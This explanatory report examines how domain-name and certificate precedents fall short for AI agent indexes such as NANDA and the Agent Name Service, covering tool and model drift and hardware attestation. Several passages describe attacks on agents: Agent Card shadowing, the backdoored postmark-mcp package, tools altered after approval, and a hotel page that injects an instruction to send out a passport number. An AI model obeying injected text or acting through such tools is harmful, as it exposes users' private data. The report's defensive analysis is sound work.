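# Where domain-name and web-certificate precedents fail for an AI agent index

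## What do domain names and web certificates vouch for, and what is an agent index?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions, often through tools such as a calendar, a database or a payment service. Some agents deal with other agents. For example, a company's purchasing agent might ask an airline's agent for a quote. To do so, it has to find the airline's agent, learn its network address, and decide whether to rely on the answer. An agent index is a service that helps with these steps by mapping an agent's name to signed information about where the agent is and what various parties claim about it.

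Designers of agent indexes borrow from two older institutions. The domain name system (DNS), coordinated by the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), turns a name such as example.com into a network address. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue the certificates used in HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. Both vouch for control of a name. But an agent can change its behavior while keeping its name, start an interaction itself, and act faster than people can respond. Project NANDA (Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture), a collaboration between researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and engineers at firms including Akamai, Cisco and Dell, has argued since 2025 that an agent index therefore needs to vouch for more than control of a name, and has designed one to do so.

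The word "index" has a second meaning in this field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) is a study that documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents. Software does not use it to look up addresses.

### From a domain name to a secure connection

Suppose a travel firm wants a website at example.com. ICANN calls the firm the registrant. The firm pays a registrar, a company that sells names to the public. The registrar then submits the name to the registry operator, the organization that maintains the database of all .com names. The database entry lists the name servers where the firm publishes its own records, including the network address of its web server.

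A customer types the name into a browser. Her computer sends it to a resolver, a server that her internet provider or another company runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it starts with a root server. According to ICANN, root servers use 13 network addresses, and a single address can lead to machines in many places. All of these machines hold a copy of the same file, which lists the addresses of the registry's servers for each top-level domain. The .com servers direct the resolver to the firm's name servers, which return the website's address.

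Each answer carries a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds a client may reuse it before asking again. With a TTL of 3,600, the resolver can return the same address for an hour, even if the firm moved its site five minutes after the first query. A longer TTL reduces traffic to the servers but delays when clients see changes.

The customer has an address, but no assurance that the machine there belongs to whoever controls example.com. An attacker on the network could have altered the DNS answer or intercepted the connection. This is why a firm setting up a secure public site registers a name and then obtains a certificate, the two steps described in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025). A certificate binds a public key to a name and is signed by a certificate authority (CA). The firm keeps the matching private key on its server.

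Before signing, the CA runs an automated check called domain validation, in which nobody at the CA phones the firm or looks at what it sells. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the procedure at a large CA that issues free certificates. Software on the firm's web server creates an account key pair and asks the CA what it must do to prove control of the domain. In the most common version, according to Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, the CA replies with a random string called a token. The firm's software then puts a file containing the token and a fingerprint of the account key at a fixed path on the site, and the CA fetches it. If the contents match, the holder of the account key can evidently publish at that domain, and the CA will issue the certificate. Another version of the check asks for a value in the domain's DNS records.

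When the customer's browser connects, the web server presents its certificate, usually with one or more others that link it to a root, a CA key already on the browser's list. The browser verifies each signature in this chain, checks that the name matches and the dates are valid, and makes the server prove that it holds the private key. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes using this machinery for a register of AI-run companies, puts the number of these checks at billions a day. A successful check establishes that the server holds a key belonging to someone who controlled example.com when the CA ran its test. It does not establish whether the key's owner is a travel firm or will deliver the tickets.

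### Who does what

ICANN coordinates the domain name system by contract but does not sell names, and its *FAQs for Registrants* refers buyers to registrars. ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023) counts more than two thousand accredited registrars, which have agreements with both ICANN and the registry operators. The registrant's agreement is with the registrar. Many people buy from resellers, which ICANN does not accredit and which answer to the registrar whose names they sell. Registrars collect contact details, which the public could once read in a directory called WHOIS. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) points out that European privacy law has left most of those records redacted, and that the identity checks behind them rest largely on what registrants report about themselves.

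Certificate authorities (CAs) check claims and sign them. For a domain-validated certificate, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. CAs also sell certificates that include an organization's name, which they check against company records, but browsers don't require these to open a secure connection. A CA can revoke a certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires.

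A root program is a browser or operating-system maker's list of accepted CAs, together with the rules for staying on it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the best-known ones. If a root program drops a CA, software that uses the list stops accepting that CA's certificates. Root programs make this decision without ICANN and have no say in who may register a name. The two systems are linked by the domain name. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) concludes that registrars become the central entities once certificates are free and automatic. Whoever controls the name at the registrar can redirect it, pass the domain check and obtain a new certificate.

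### MCP and the Agent Card

A language model without tools can only list the steps of a task, which the user then carries out by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server offers a list of tools, such as a search function or a booking function, and the application's model chooses one and calls it with arguments. Since the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the tool list has come with a time to live (TTL), so a client can store the list for a stated time, much as a DNS resolver stores an address.

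MCP servers already have a central directory, which relies on older systems, including the domain name system (DNS). Publishers log in through GitHub, the code-hosting site (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*). Those who want a name based on a domain must also place proof that they control it in the domain's DNS records. The directory stores only descriptions of the servers and leaves the security of their code to the package registries that host it.

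An agent uses MCP to call a tool and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, to delegate work to another agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, with its model, memory, tools and plan hidden. The delegating agent instead gets an Agent Card, a short file at a fixed path on the other agent's domain. The card must give the agent's name, description, version, skills and contact points. The provider's identity and a digital signature are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

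A client that fetches the card over HTTPS learns from the certificate which domain served it. The certificate does not verify the card's contents, which the publisher writes. In an attack that security researchers call shadowing, an attacker copies a respected agent's card and changes only the address to which clients send work. A signature lets the client detect this change if it already knows whose key to expect. Ghumare writes in the guide's second part that signing establishes the card's integrity but not whether the organization behind the key deserves the work. A standard registry is first on the guide's list of what A2A lacks. A client can find the card if it knows the domain. If it knows only that it needs a route planner, it has to consult a catalog, and the protocol does not specify which one.

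Agents may search for a function, whereas DNS looks up names, and this difference is a large part of the case for an agent index. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) makes this argument with the example of a medical diagnosis agent. The paper also warns that when agents describe themselves, a malicious one can advertise itself as a financial advisor to attract traffic.

### A lookup in NANDA's 2025 design

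*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between a small record that rarely changes and a larger document that can change often. Its running example is a translation agent at Salesforce, the business-software company.

The client sends the agent's name to the index. The index returns an AgentAddr, a record with the agent's identifier, a TTL, a signature, and the web address of a second document, AgentFacts. The record may also hold the address of a routing service and an alternative address for AgentFacts on neutral infrastructure, so that the agent's operator does not learn who is asking. The client fetches AgentFacts and checks its signatures and expiry dates. It then reads the agent's skills, certifications and endpoints (the addresses where the agent accepts requests), and connects to one of the endpoints. When the agent moves, its operator updates AgentFacts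 but not the index.

The AgentAddr is supposed to fit in 120 bytes, but in the paper's own sample, the identifier, the name and the first web address already total 130 characters, without the other two addresses and the signature. A compact encoding would save some of that, but 120 bytes is best read as a target.

Three parties can sign data in this process. The index resolver, the server that answers the query, signs the AgentAddr. Credential issuers sign AgentFacts as verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for machine-checkable claims. A routing service, where the agent uses one, may sign a temporary token for the connection. The resolver's signature therefore covers the pointers and identifies who controls the record, but any assurance about the agent's skill or safety has to come from the credential issuers.

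The paper is less clear about who those issuers are. It requires an issuer that NANDA's trust framework or an industry authority has authorized, yet it also describes agents that sign their own AgentFacts and allows self-certification. In the worked example, Salesforce both provides the agent and issues its certification. A speaker in a conference talk published by AI Engineer says small businesses and individuals join by filling out an AgentFacts form and publishing the result to the index. Until someone else signs it, the form contains only what the operator chose to write.

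*Beyond DNS* also makes fetching the AgentFacts document optional, for when a client wants to evaluate trust or check a capability. A client that uses the routing service can reach an endpoint without it. For some companies, the index would hold only a pointer to the company's own registry, which applies its own rules. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that this means lower-quality information about agents that their companies control tightly.

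The design still depends on DNS and web certificates. AgentFacts sits at ordinary web addresses, so a client needs DNS and a certificate to fetch it. The sample's identifier for verifying Salesforce is also of a type that resolves through the domain salesforce.com.

The NANDA papers are working drafts, and their figures are design targets. *Beyond DNS* promises lookups in under a second for trillions of agents but reports no measurement of a running index at that scale. Its status table marks two of its seven goals, fast endpoint changes and private lookup, as partly open. The paper ends with eight open questions, including who may issue credentials and whether an agent may update its own description. The project has since revised the architecture, and *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web* presents the index as a layer that directs a client to whichever discovery system applies.

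### Four claims behind the word "trusted"

People who call an agent trusted may have any of four claims in mind. Take an agent that books flights at agent.example.com.

*Control of a name* means that the party answering at agent.example.com controls that domain. *Legal identity of the operator* means that a particular company or person runs the agent and could be held to account. Control of a name doesn't always establish the operator's identity, because a platform may host thousands of customers' agents under its own domain, which then identifies the platform. *Integrity of the software* means that the agent is running a particular, unaltered program, which an inspector can identify by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code. *Expected behavior* means that the agent will, for example, book the flight a traveler asked for, stay within the budget and keep her passport number private.

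None of these claims implies the next. A fraudster can register a misspelling of a bank's domain name and get a valid certificate for it. A reputable company can run software that someone has tampered with, and unaltered software can still do harm when a hostile message misleads the model inside it.

| Claim | Domain-validated certificate | A2A Agent Card | NANDA AgentFacts (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
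| Control of a name | Yes; the CA tests it | Indirectly, through the certificate of the domain that serves the card | Yes, together with the signed AgentAddr |
| Legal identity of the operator | No | Optional provider field, self-declared | Provider and jurisdiction fields; assurance depends on the issuer |
| Integrity of the software | No | Version label only | Promised; no hash field in the published schema |
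| Expected behavior | No | Self-declared skills | Fields for audits and certifications; assurance depends on the issuer |

When Raskar and colleagues compare AgentFacts with the Agent Card, they say AgentFacts includes a hash of the agent's software bill of materials, the list of components from which a program is built. But the full schema in the paper's appendix has a version number and no such hash. The schema does have fields for evidence about behavior, including a performance score, the date of the last audit and an identifier for the auditor. Either an outside auditor or the provider may fill them in.

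NANDA's central complaint about the web's model concerns the three cells marked "No". Raskar and colleagues write that a "TLS cert only proves you own a domain" (TLS is the encryption protocol inside HTTPS) and that it carries no information about an agent's code or behavior. They conclude that agents need signed proofs of capability and instant revocation. Singh and colleagues also criticize trust based on ownership, but they include several NANDA researchers, so their survey adds little independent support. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, makes the same criticism separately and more exactly. It says that a certificate binds a key to a domain name, but the recipient still does not know who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorized its deployment. Giving both sides a certificate, as is common between servers, does not provide that information.

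The complaint is correct about domain-validated certificates, except for the word "own", since the CA's check with the token and the file tests only control of the domain. Proposals differ on what designers should do about this. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* finds domain names with HTTPS adequate for telling the right agent from an impostor, with each agent given its own subdomain and certificate. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) keeps the domain check as the entry test for its registry, then ties the name to a public key and a version and records the evidence in a transparency log, a public append-only record. *How to Count AIs* would keep the chain of certificates and put a state or a state-designated authority at the root, to establish who owns what.

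NANDA's case for a new kind of index depends partly on the shortcomings of certificates. It also depends on someone being able to check an agent's code and conduct well enough for a signature on the result to be useful, and on that result staying true for as long as clients rely on it.

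## What does a name guarantee when the agent behind it can change?

If a client connects to agent.example.com twice, a month apart, and the certificate check succeeds both times, it has reached the same name, but the booking agent there may behave quite differently the second time.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, treat this as a problem of reference. They call a safety claim bound if a later party can trace the system's name to the configuration someone tested, and unbound otherwise. The configuration includes the model's weights, its standing instructions, its tools and filters, and the hardware and software that serve it. An unbound claim may still be true of the system an auditor tested in March, but a customer in June can't tell whether she is using that system.

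### Five changes to a booking agent

Suppose a travel firm runs an agent. The agent's program sits on the firm's servers and sends each request to a model that another company hosts. The firm has published an Agent Card and the name of the model, and an inspector has recorded a hash of the program. A small engineering company has tried the agent, liked it, and given it a payment card to book staff travel. Over the next year, the agent changes five times.

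In March the company that hosts the model replaces the weights behind the model's name. The new version agrees more readily with users, and when an engineer insists that a 35-minute connection is plenty, it books the flight without objecting. Similarly, in April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI rolled the update back within four days, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount, and the label GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. The travel firm learns of the host's change from an announcement, if there is one, or from odd answers. Sometimes the host doesn't know that the model's behavior has changed either. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to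 one model.

In May the travel firm adds a line to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to list a partner airline first. The firm's staff can read the new line, and in principle the model's host can too, because it receives the instructions with every request, but customers and other agents can't. Someone may also make such an edit without permission. In three incidents in 2025, altered instructions went live in the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues attribute these to rogue employees or bad updates.

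In July, the outside company that runs the agent's seat-selection tool on an MCP server changes the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways to make such a change maliciously. A publisher can swap a tool's description after a security review, add a back door to the code without changing the tool's interface, or make a series of edits that are each too small to raise an alarm. Any client can detect a new description by comparing the tool list with an earlier copy, but this comparison won't reveal a back door in code on someone else's server.

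By September the agent's memory has changed its behavior. The agent keeps notes on past bookings, and because most of its customers take the cheapest fare, it has stopped offering refundable tickets, though nobody decided that it should. The firm could read the notes, but it would have to guess how they will affect the next booking. Outsiders can't read the notes, and shouldn't be able to, because they describe other people's trips.

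In November the agent looks up a hotel whose web page includes a sentence saying that agents must send the guest's passport number to a given address before reserving. If the model treats this as an instruction, the agent's behavior changes for that task. This is prompt injection, and whoever wrote the page is responsible for it. The travel firm might find the sentence later in its logs. An inspector who tests the agent the next morning will find nothing wrong, unless the agent saved the sentence in its memory, in which case the effect lasts.

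The table shows which public signs of the agent's identity each change would alter. The entries apply if the hash covers the firm's program but not the hosted model or the outside tool.

| Change | Domain | Certificate | Agent Card | Code hash | Declared model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights behind the model's name | No | No | No | No | Only if the host issues a new version name and the firm publishes it |
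| Edited instructions | No | No | Only if the firm rewrites its description | Only if the hashed program contains the instructions | No |
| Altered outside tool | No | No | Only if the firm lists a new skill | No | No |
| Accumulated memory | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hostile text on a page | No | No | No | No | No |

The certificate changes when the firm renews it, but renewal follows a schedule, whether or not the agent has changed. In the last three columns, a change is visible only where the firm or the model's host has arranged to reveal it. For instance, the firm could put its instructions inside the hashed program, and some designers would tie the certificate to a version of the software. Hashing is less useful for memory and hostile text, because the program reads both as data and is not itself altered. The firm could hash the memory too, but the hash would change after every booking,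 and a customer could not tell from that whether the agent had got worse.

### Websites change too

Changing behind a fixed name is not obviously unique to agents. News sites replace their front pages every hour and shops rewrite their checkouts while keeping the same names and certificates, and people still use them. Certificates never guaranteed a page's content, so people rely on their own judgment and on browsers that limit what a page can do to the rest of the computer. On this view, the designers of agent indexes are criticizing domain names for not doing something they were never meant to do.

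The comparison in *Upgrade or Switch* is a weak answer to this objection. Raskar and colleagues compare agents with static pages, which their table describes as immutable files, and with cloud functions that keep no memory between calls. The objection rests on the example of an online shop that remembers its customers and changes daily, and the table has no column for that.

Someone reading a website judges each page as it comes and can close the tab if a fare has doubled since yesterday. But people often approve an agent's tool once, and the agent then uses it without showing them anything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how programs that run agents usually offer a choice between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow". Someone who picks "Always Allow" so that a tool can read source code has also allowed it to read passwords later, and people who tire of the prompts pick that option.

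A user's approval can also stay in force after the approved tool changes. *ETDI* (2025) observes that MCP clients often recognize an approved tool by its name and don't check its full definition again at each use. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number, 1.0, but starts searching the user's documents for financial files. *SchemaCaps* (2026) tested this on working software at the end of September 2026. The test widened the inputs that an approved tool accepts, had each client fetch the tool list again, and then called the tool with a value that only the new definition allowed. None of the six setups whose behavior the test could determine asked for a new approval. The documentation of two more, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, describes no such check. The TTL on MCP's tool lists doesn't prevent this, because it governs only when a client fetches the list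 again, which the client can do without asking the user.

So the reply is right about how people use agents today, but wrong to treat this as a difference between agents and all older technology. Someone who installs a web browser approves it once and then receives new versions for years without reading the code. A program that calls a payment company's API, the interface through which one program uses another, acts on the response without anyone reading it, and the company can change what happens behind that interface. Even on the web, a reader can judge only what she sees, and a checkout page can look the same while its script sends her card number somewhere new. Conversely, a traveler who reads an agent's draft itinerary before paying is in much the same position as someone reading a web page. The important difference is whether a person reviews the result before it takes effect, which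 depends on how people set up the agent.

This makes software packages a closer precedent than websites. Programmers have long dealt with packages that change, and Ristea and Mavroudis describe the resulting safeguards. Registries bind a name and a version number to one published file. A project can keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything it depends on, and the installer can check each download against a hash. Some of these safeguards were responses to accidents, such as the 2016 removal of left-pad, a small package, from the npm registry, which broke thousands of other programs' builds.

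Applied to an agent's tools, the same approach would have users approve one version and then approve each change, which would produce many requests. Over the tool updates that *SchemaCaps* examined, asking again after every change to a definition would have produced 2,004 requests for approval, 807 of them for changes to only a title or description. Asking only about changes to the inputs would have produced 1,197. Users who get that many prompts are likely to choose "Always Allow", which caused the original problem. Skipping the 807 is also risky, because a model picks its tools by reading their descriptions, and a changed description can affect which ones it picks.

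### The Postmark package

Postmark sends email on behalf of other firms' applications. In 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Postmark's security alert, the publisher was an impersonator who "built trust over 15 versions" and then, in version 1.0.16, added a back door that sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published any MCP server on npm.

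ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious release to September 17. If those dates are right, the publisher went through 15 harmless versions in two days, a much shorter wait than the phrase about trust suggests. The version number was poor evidence of a track record because those releases took almost no effort to make. The public vulnerability database OSV published its record of the back door, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26, nine days after the malicious release.

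People rightly cite the postmark-mcp case as proof that a trusted tool can become malicious, but a check on the name would also have helped. A directory that made publishers prove control of Postmark's domain could have kept an impersonator from using a name based on it. That check would not have stopped a publisher who built a good reputation under his own name and then added the same back door. Version pinning would have protected users in both cases, because the back door arrived under a new version number. Users who had fixed the package at an earlier version would have kept the harmless code, while those who accepted whatever npm offered under the name postmark-mcp got the back door.

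### How often tools change

Most changes to tools are ordinary maintenance. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP directory from April 30 to July 28. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers never changed during the study, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes. Because the same servers change repeatedly, compounding the daily rate of change over a month would predict that 35.8% of entries change, three times the actual figure.

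New servers change most often. Among servers that arrived early enough for Bharti to follow them for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per thousand server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. An approval given in a server's first days is therefore more likely to go out of date than a later one. These figures cover only the directory's entries, whose descriptions can't exceed 100 characters. The study did not observe the tool lists that agents read, which come from the servers themselves.

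In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers and compared each server's first release with its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. These changes accumulated over each server's whole life, which may be a month or a year, so they can't be compared with Bharti's monthly rate. Liu, Hu and colleagues also simulated updates to 123 servers while keeping each agent's own model and program the same. GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools lowered scores, while removing redundant tools made little difference.

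Both studies compare what publishers wrote or released, whereas *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what tools returned. The researchers installed 16 published servers at fixed versions, sent the 59 tools the same inputs eleven times over eleven weeks, removed details such as timestamps, and checked the responses against the first recording. Seven tools had changed their responses, three of them after a reinstall of the same version. The sample is small, and a different response isn't necessarily malicious, since a tool can pass on data from somewhere else. But the finding weakens the package precedent a little, because a fixed version number did not keep the tool's behaviour the same. A hash of the tool's definition would have missed all seven cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a tool that copies data to an outsider while returning the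 usual answer, as an email tool could do by adding a blind copy.

### How often hosted models change

The best-known evidence of drift in hosted models is a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), it found measurable shifts in the accuracy, formatting and safety behavior of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and people often overstate what it showed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that it compared explicitly different versions. It therefore established that a product name can cover several models, but left open whether a model changes while its version label stays the same.

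Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tried to measure how often hosted language models change. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each candidate, and some hosts report the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the answer. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, so they flagged a change only when a shift was large both in itself and compared with that endpoint's history. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where a user might expect the most stability. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked hosts about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius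 declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It looks for inputs that a model sometimes answers starting with one word and sometimes with another, because even a slight change to the model can make it start with the same word every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, but the two projects used different endpoints and tests, so the difference doesn't show that hosts now change their models more often. Together AI had announced one of the eight changes in its public changelog, which said that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to another model twice the size. A program that kept requesting the old name would still have received answers. At the average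 prices in this study, testing an endpoint every hour costs about 52 cents a year, so an agent index could afford to detect changes in hosted models. The test would not show what had changed or whether it mattered for booking flights.

Hosts could report which configuration produced each response. OpenAI has come closest to this by returning a code, called a system fingerprint, that it says identifies the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, always sending the same prompt from the same account. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and the most common code never made up more than 18.8% of the total. The codes varied even for the four names that included a date, which developers take to mean that the model is fixed.

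Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is a stable reference. Their evidence supports this well for configurations, but it doesn't show that the models behaved differently each time the code changed, since hardware and serving software can alter the code too. The 2025 tracking project also tested one of the dated names, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and detected no change in it from June to December. The periods don't overlap, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of the differences behind the codes have little effect on the answers. If so, an auditor would have a model name that can stay the same through real changes and a code that can change when little else has. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface, so outsiders have to test the model to find out whether it has changed.

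## Can a registry prove which software an agent is running?

One remedy for silent change is a code-integrity attestation, a signed statement that an agent is running particular software. With it, the travel firm's customers could refuse any version of the booking agent that nobody had inspected. But it is hard to find a signer that can verify what is running on the firm's servers and has no reason to lie about it. Two candidates are a registry and the processor inside the server.

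### Registering a version with the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives every version of an agent its own name and certificate. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The lead author works at GoDaddy, a domain registrar that is also building hosting, registration and a marketplace for agents (GoDaddy, *Building Trust at Internet Scale*, 2025). The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, accepted ANS as a project on November 10, 2026 (3BL Media, *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*, 2026). According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on ANS's first steering committee, and the IETF has not endorsed the design.

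To register version 1.0.0, the travel firm sends a request to a Registration Authority (RA). The request must contain the agent's domain, a version number, at least one address where the agent accepts work, and a request for a certificate. The RA uses the same kind of challenge as Let's Encrypt to check that the firm controls agent.example.com.

The RA then obtains two certificates. A public CA issues the server certificate for agent.example.com, as it would for any website, and a firm that already has a server certificate can keep it. A private CA issues the identity certificate, which covers the versioned name ans://v1.0.0.agent.example.com. Industry rules forbid public CAs from putting a name of this form in a server certificate, so clients have to install the private CA's root key before they can check the identity certificate.

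Finally, the RA signs a record of the registration and adds it to a transparency log, where others can detect later changes. The firm gets its certificates and DNS records to publish, one of which points to the log entry. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, registration in the company's live service begins the same way, with an automatic domain check for GoDaddy domains.

A client can choose how much to check, but no tier examines the agent's program. At the Bronze tier, the client checks only the server certificate, as a browser would. At Silver it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records, and at Gold it confirms that the log contains the registration.

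When two ANS agents connect, the caller presents its identity certificate, so the answering agent can identify the caller's version. The answering agent presents only its server certificate, which doesn't change between versions. The caller is supposed to match that certificate's fingerprint against a log entry. But if versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0 are both active and use the same server certificate, the fingerprint matches both entries. The caller can then confirm that it has reached a registered agent at agent.example.com, but not which version answered.

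### What the operator has to declare

When the firm edits its agent's instructions in May, it is supposed to register version 1.1.0. The RA repeats the domain check, the private CA issues a new identity certificate, and the RA adds a log entry linked to the previous one. Courtney and colleagues describe a software kit that does all this with a single command. A firm could build the command into its release process, so that an honest developer would rarely forget to register a new version.

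Plans for handling an agent's old version after an update have changed. In October 2025, GoDaddy said that any version change would immediately revoke the previous identity certificate. Later, Courtney described a grace period of 24 to 72 hours in *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*. Under the April 2026 draft, both versions stay active, and the RA sets no deadline for retiring the old one.

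Every version of the plan depends on the firm reporting the change, because the RA never receives the program. Before activating a registration, the RA checks the domain, the files that describe the agent's interfaces, whether the domain signs its DNS records and, where applicable, the organization's identity. Afterwards, a monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published descriptions with what the RA recorded. If the firm edits the instructions without registering a new version, nothing that the RA or the monitoring service checks will change, and a client's three Gold-tier checks will still succeed. When the model's host replaced the weights in March, the firm may not have known there was a change to register.

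A version number does not identify a program either. Under the draft, a firm undoes a faulty release by deploying the old code under a new number, such as 1.0.2, so the same program has two names. A careless or dishonest firm could also run two programs under one name, and the RA would have no way of knowing.

Courtney and colleagues introduce their design with the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. ANS would record the update if the supplier declared it, but a supplier trying to hide the update would not declare it. In the draft, they claim only to prove "which version was declared and when", and they list attestation of running software as future work.

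Some of the publicity makes claims about agents' code that the April draft doesn't support. Courtney writes that identity certificates cryptographically bind agents to specific code versions. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Agent Name Service (ANS) would let people verify whether an agent's code and operational history "remain authentic and unchanged". The project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, claims only to establish identity. In November, It's FOSS listed what a system receiving a request can check: that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent holds the right key.

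A declaration of which version an agent is running is still useful in a dispute after payment, though less so to a purchasing agent deciding whether to pay. If the agent signs a booking with the key for version 1.0.0, the firm will struggle to claim later that another version made it. If a customer can prove that the software had changed before the booking, the signature is dated evidence of a false statement.

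### Hashes and bills of materials

A registry could ask for a hash of the program along with the version number. Changing even one character of a program changes its hash, so anyone with a copy can compute its hash and compare it with the registered one. But the customer of a hosted agent has no copy, and the firm hosting it could register the hash of one program while running another.

In its 2025 design, GoDaddy said that each log entry would include a hash of the agent's configuration, but the sample entry beneath that sentence has no hash. In the 2026 draft, the RA hashes the agent's description, if the firm submits one. That hash would expose tampering with the published description but not a change to the program.

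A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. When researchers find a flaw in a component, a firm can search its SBOMs for that component instead of taking its programs apart. An ANS registrant can link to an SBOM from the agent's metadata file. In the draft's example of a customer-support agent, an outside auditor issued the security report, but the operator issued the SBOM itself. The hash beside the SBOM lets a reader check whether someone has edited the list, but not whether the list matches the program. The SBOM is dated February 1, and the registration of version 1.5.0 is dated March 5. The list may still have been accurate in March, but its entry doesn't include a version number.

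Even an accurate list would not have protected the first users of postmark-mcp. On the day of the malicious release, an SBOM would have shown version 1.0.16, but OSV had not yet recorded the back door.

### Evidence from the hardware

Remote attestation replaces the firm's word with evidence from the processor. Some server processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as the main versions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys.

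The usual terms for attestation come from RFC 9334, which the IETF published in January 2023. The RFC distinguishes three roles. The attester is the machine whose state is in question, here the server running the booking agent. The verifier examines the evidence. The relying party, here the engineering company's purchasing agent, acts on the result. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) applies these roles to AI agents, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines the RFC with records of what an agent did.

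When the firm starts the booking agent, the processor hashes the software as it loads. The purchasing agent sends a random number, which the processor puts in a report with the hash so that the firm can't replay an old report. The processor signs the report with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hash with a list of approved software, and sends the result to the purchasing agent. The report also has to include the key that protects the connection. Otherwise the firm could obtain a valid report from one machine and answer requests from another.

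According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE's design, how current the approved list is, and trust in the manufacturer's attestation service. Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware by attaching devices to a server's memory, and someone who obtains a genuine processor's signing key can sign reports about software that isn't running. For a hosted agent, the operator or its cloud provider has physical access, so the protection is weakest against some of the people whose claims it is meant to replace.

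Several projects adapt remote attestation to agents. The Trusted Agent Platform, which *Who Governs the Machine?* describes, puts several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their hashes into a single identity, so a customer could check the booking agent together with, for example, the agent that takes payment. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, in which agents on Intel hardware and agents on AMD hardware check each other. Language models mostly run on graphics processors, which a TEE on the main processor doesn't cover. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports work that extends the protection to graphics processors.

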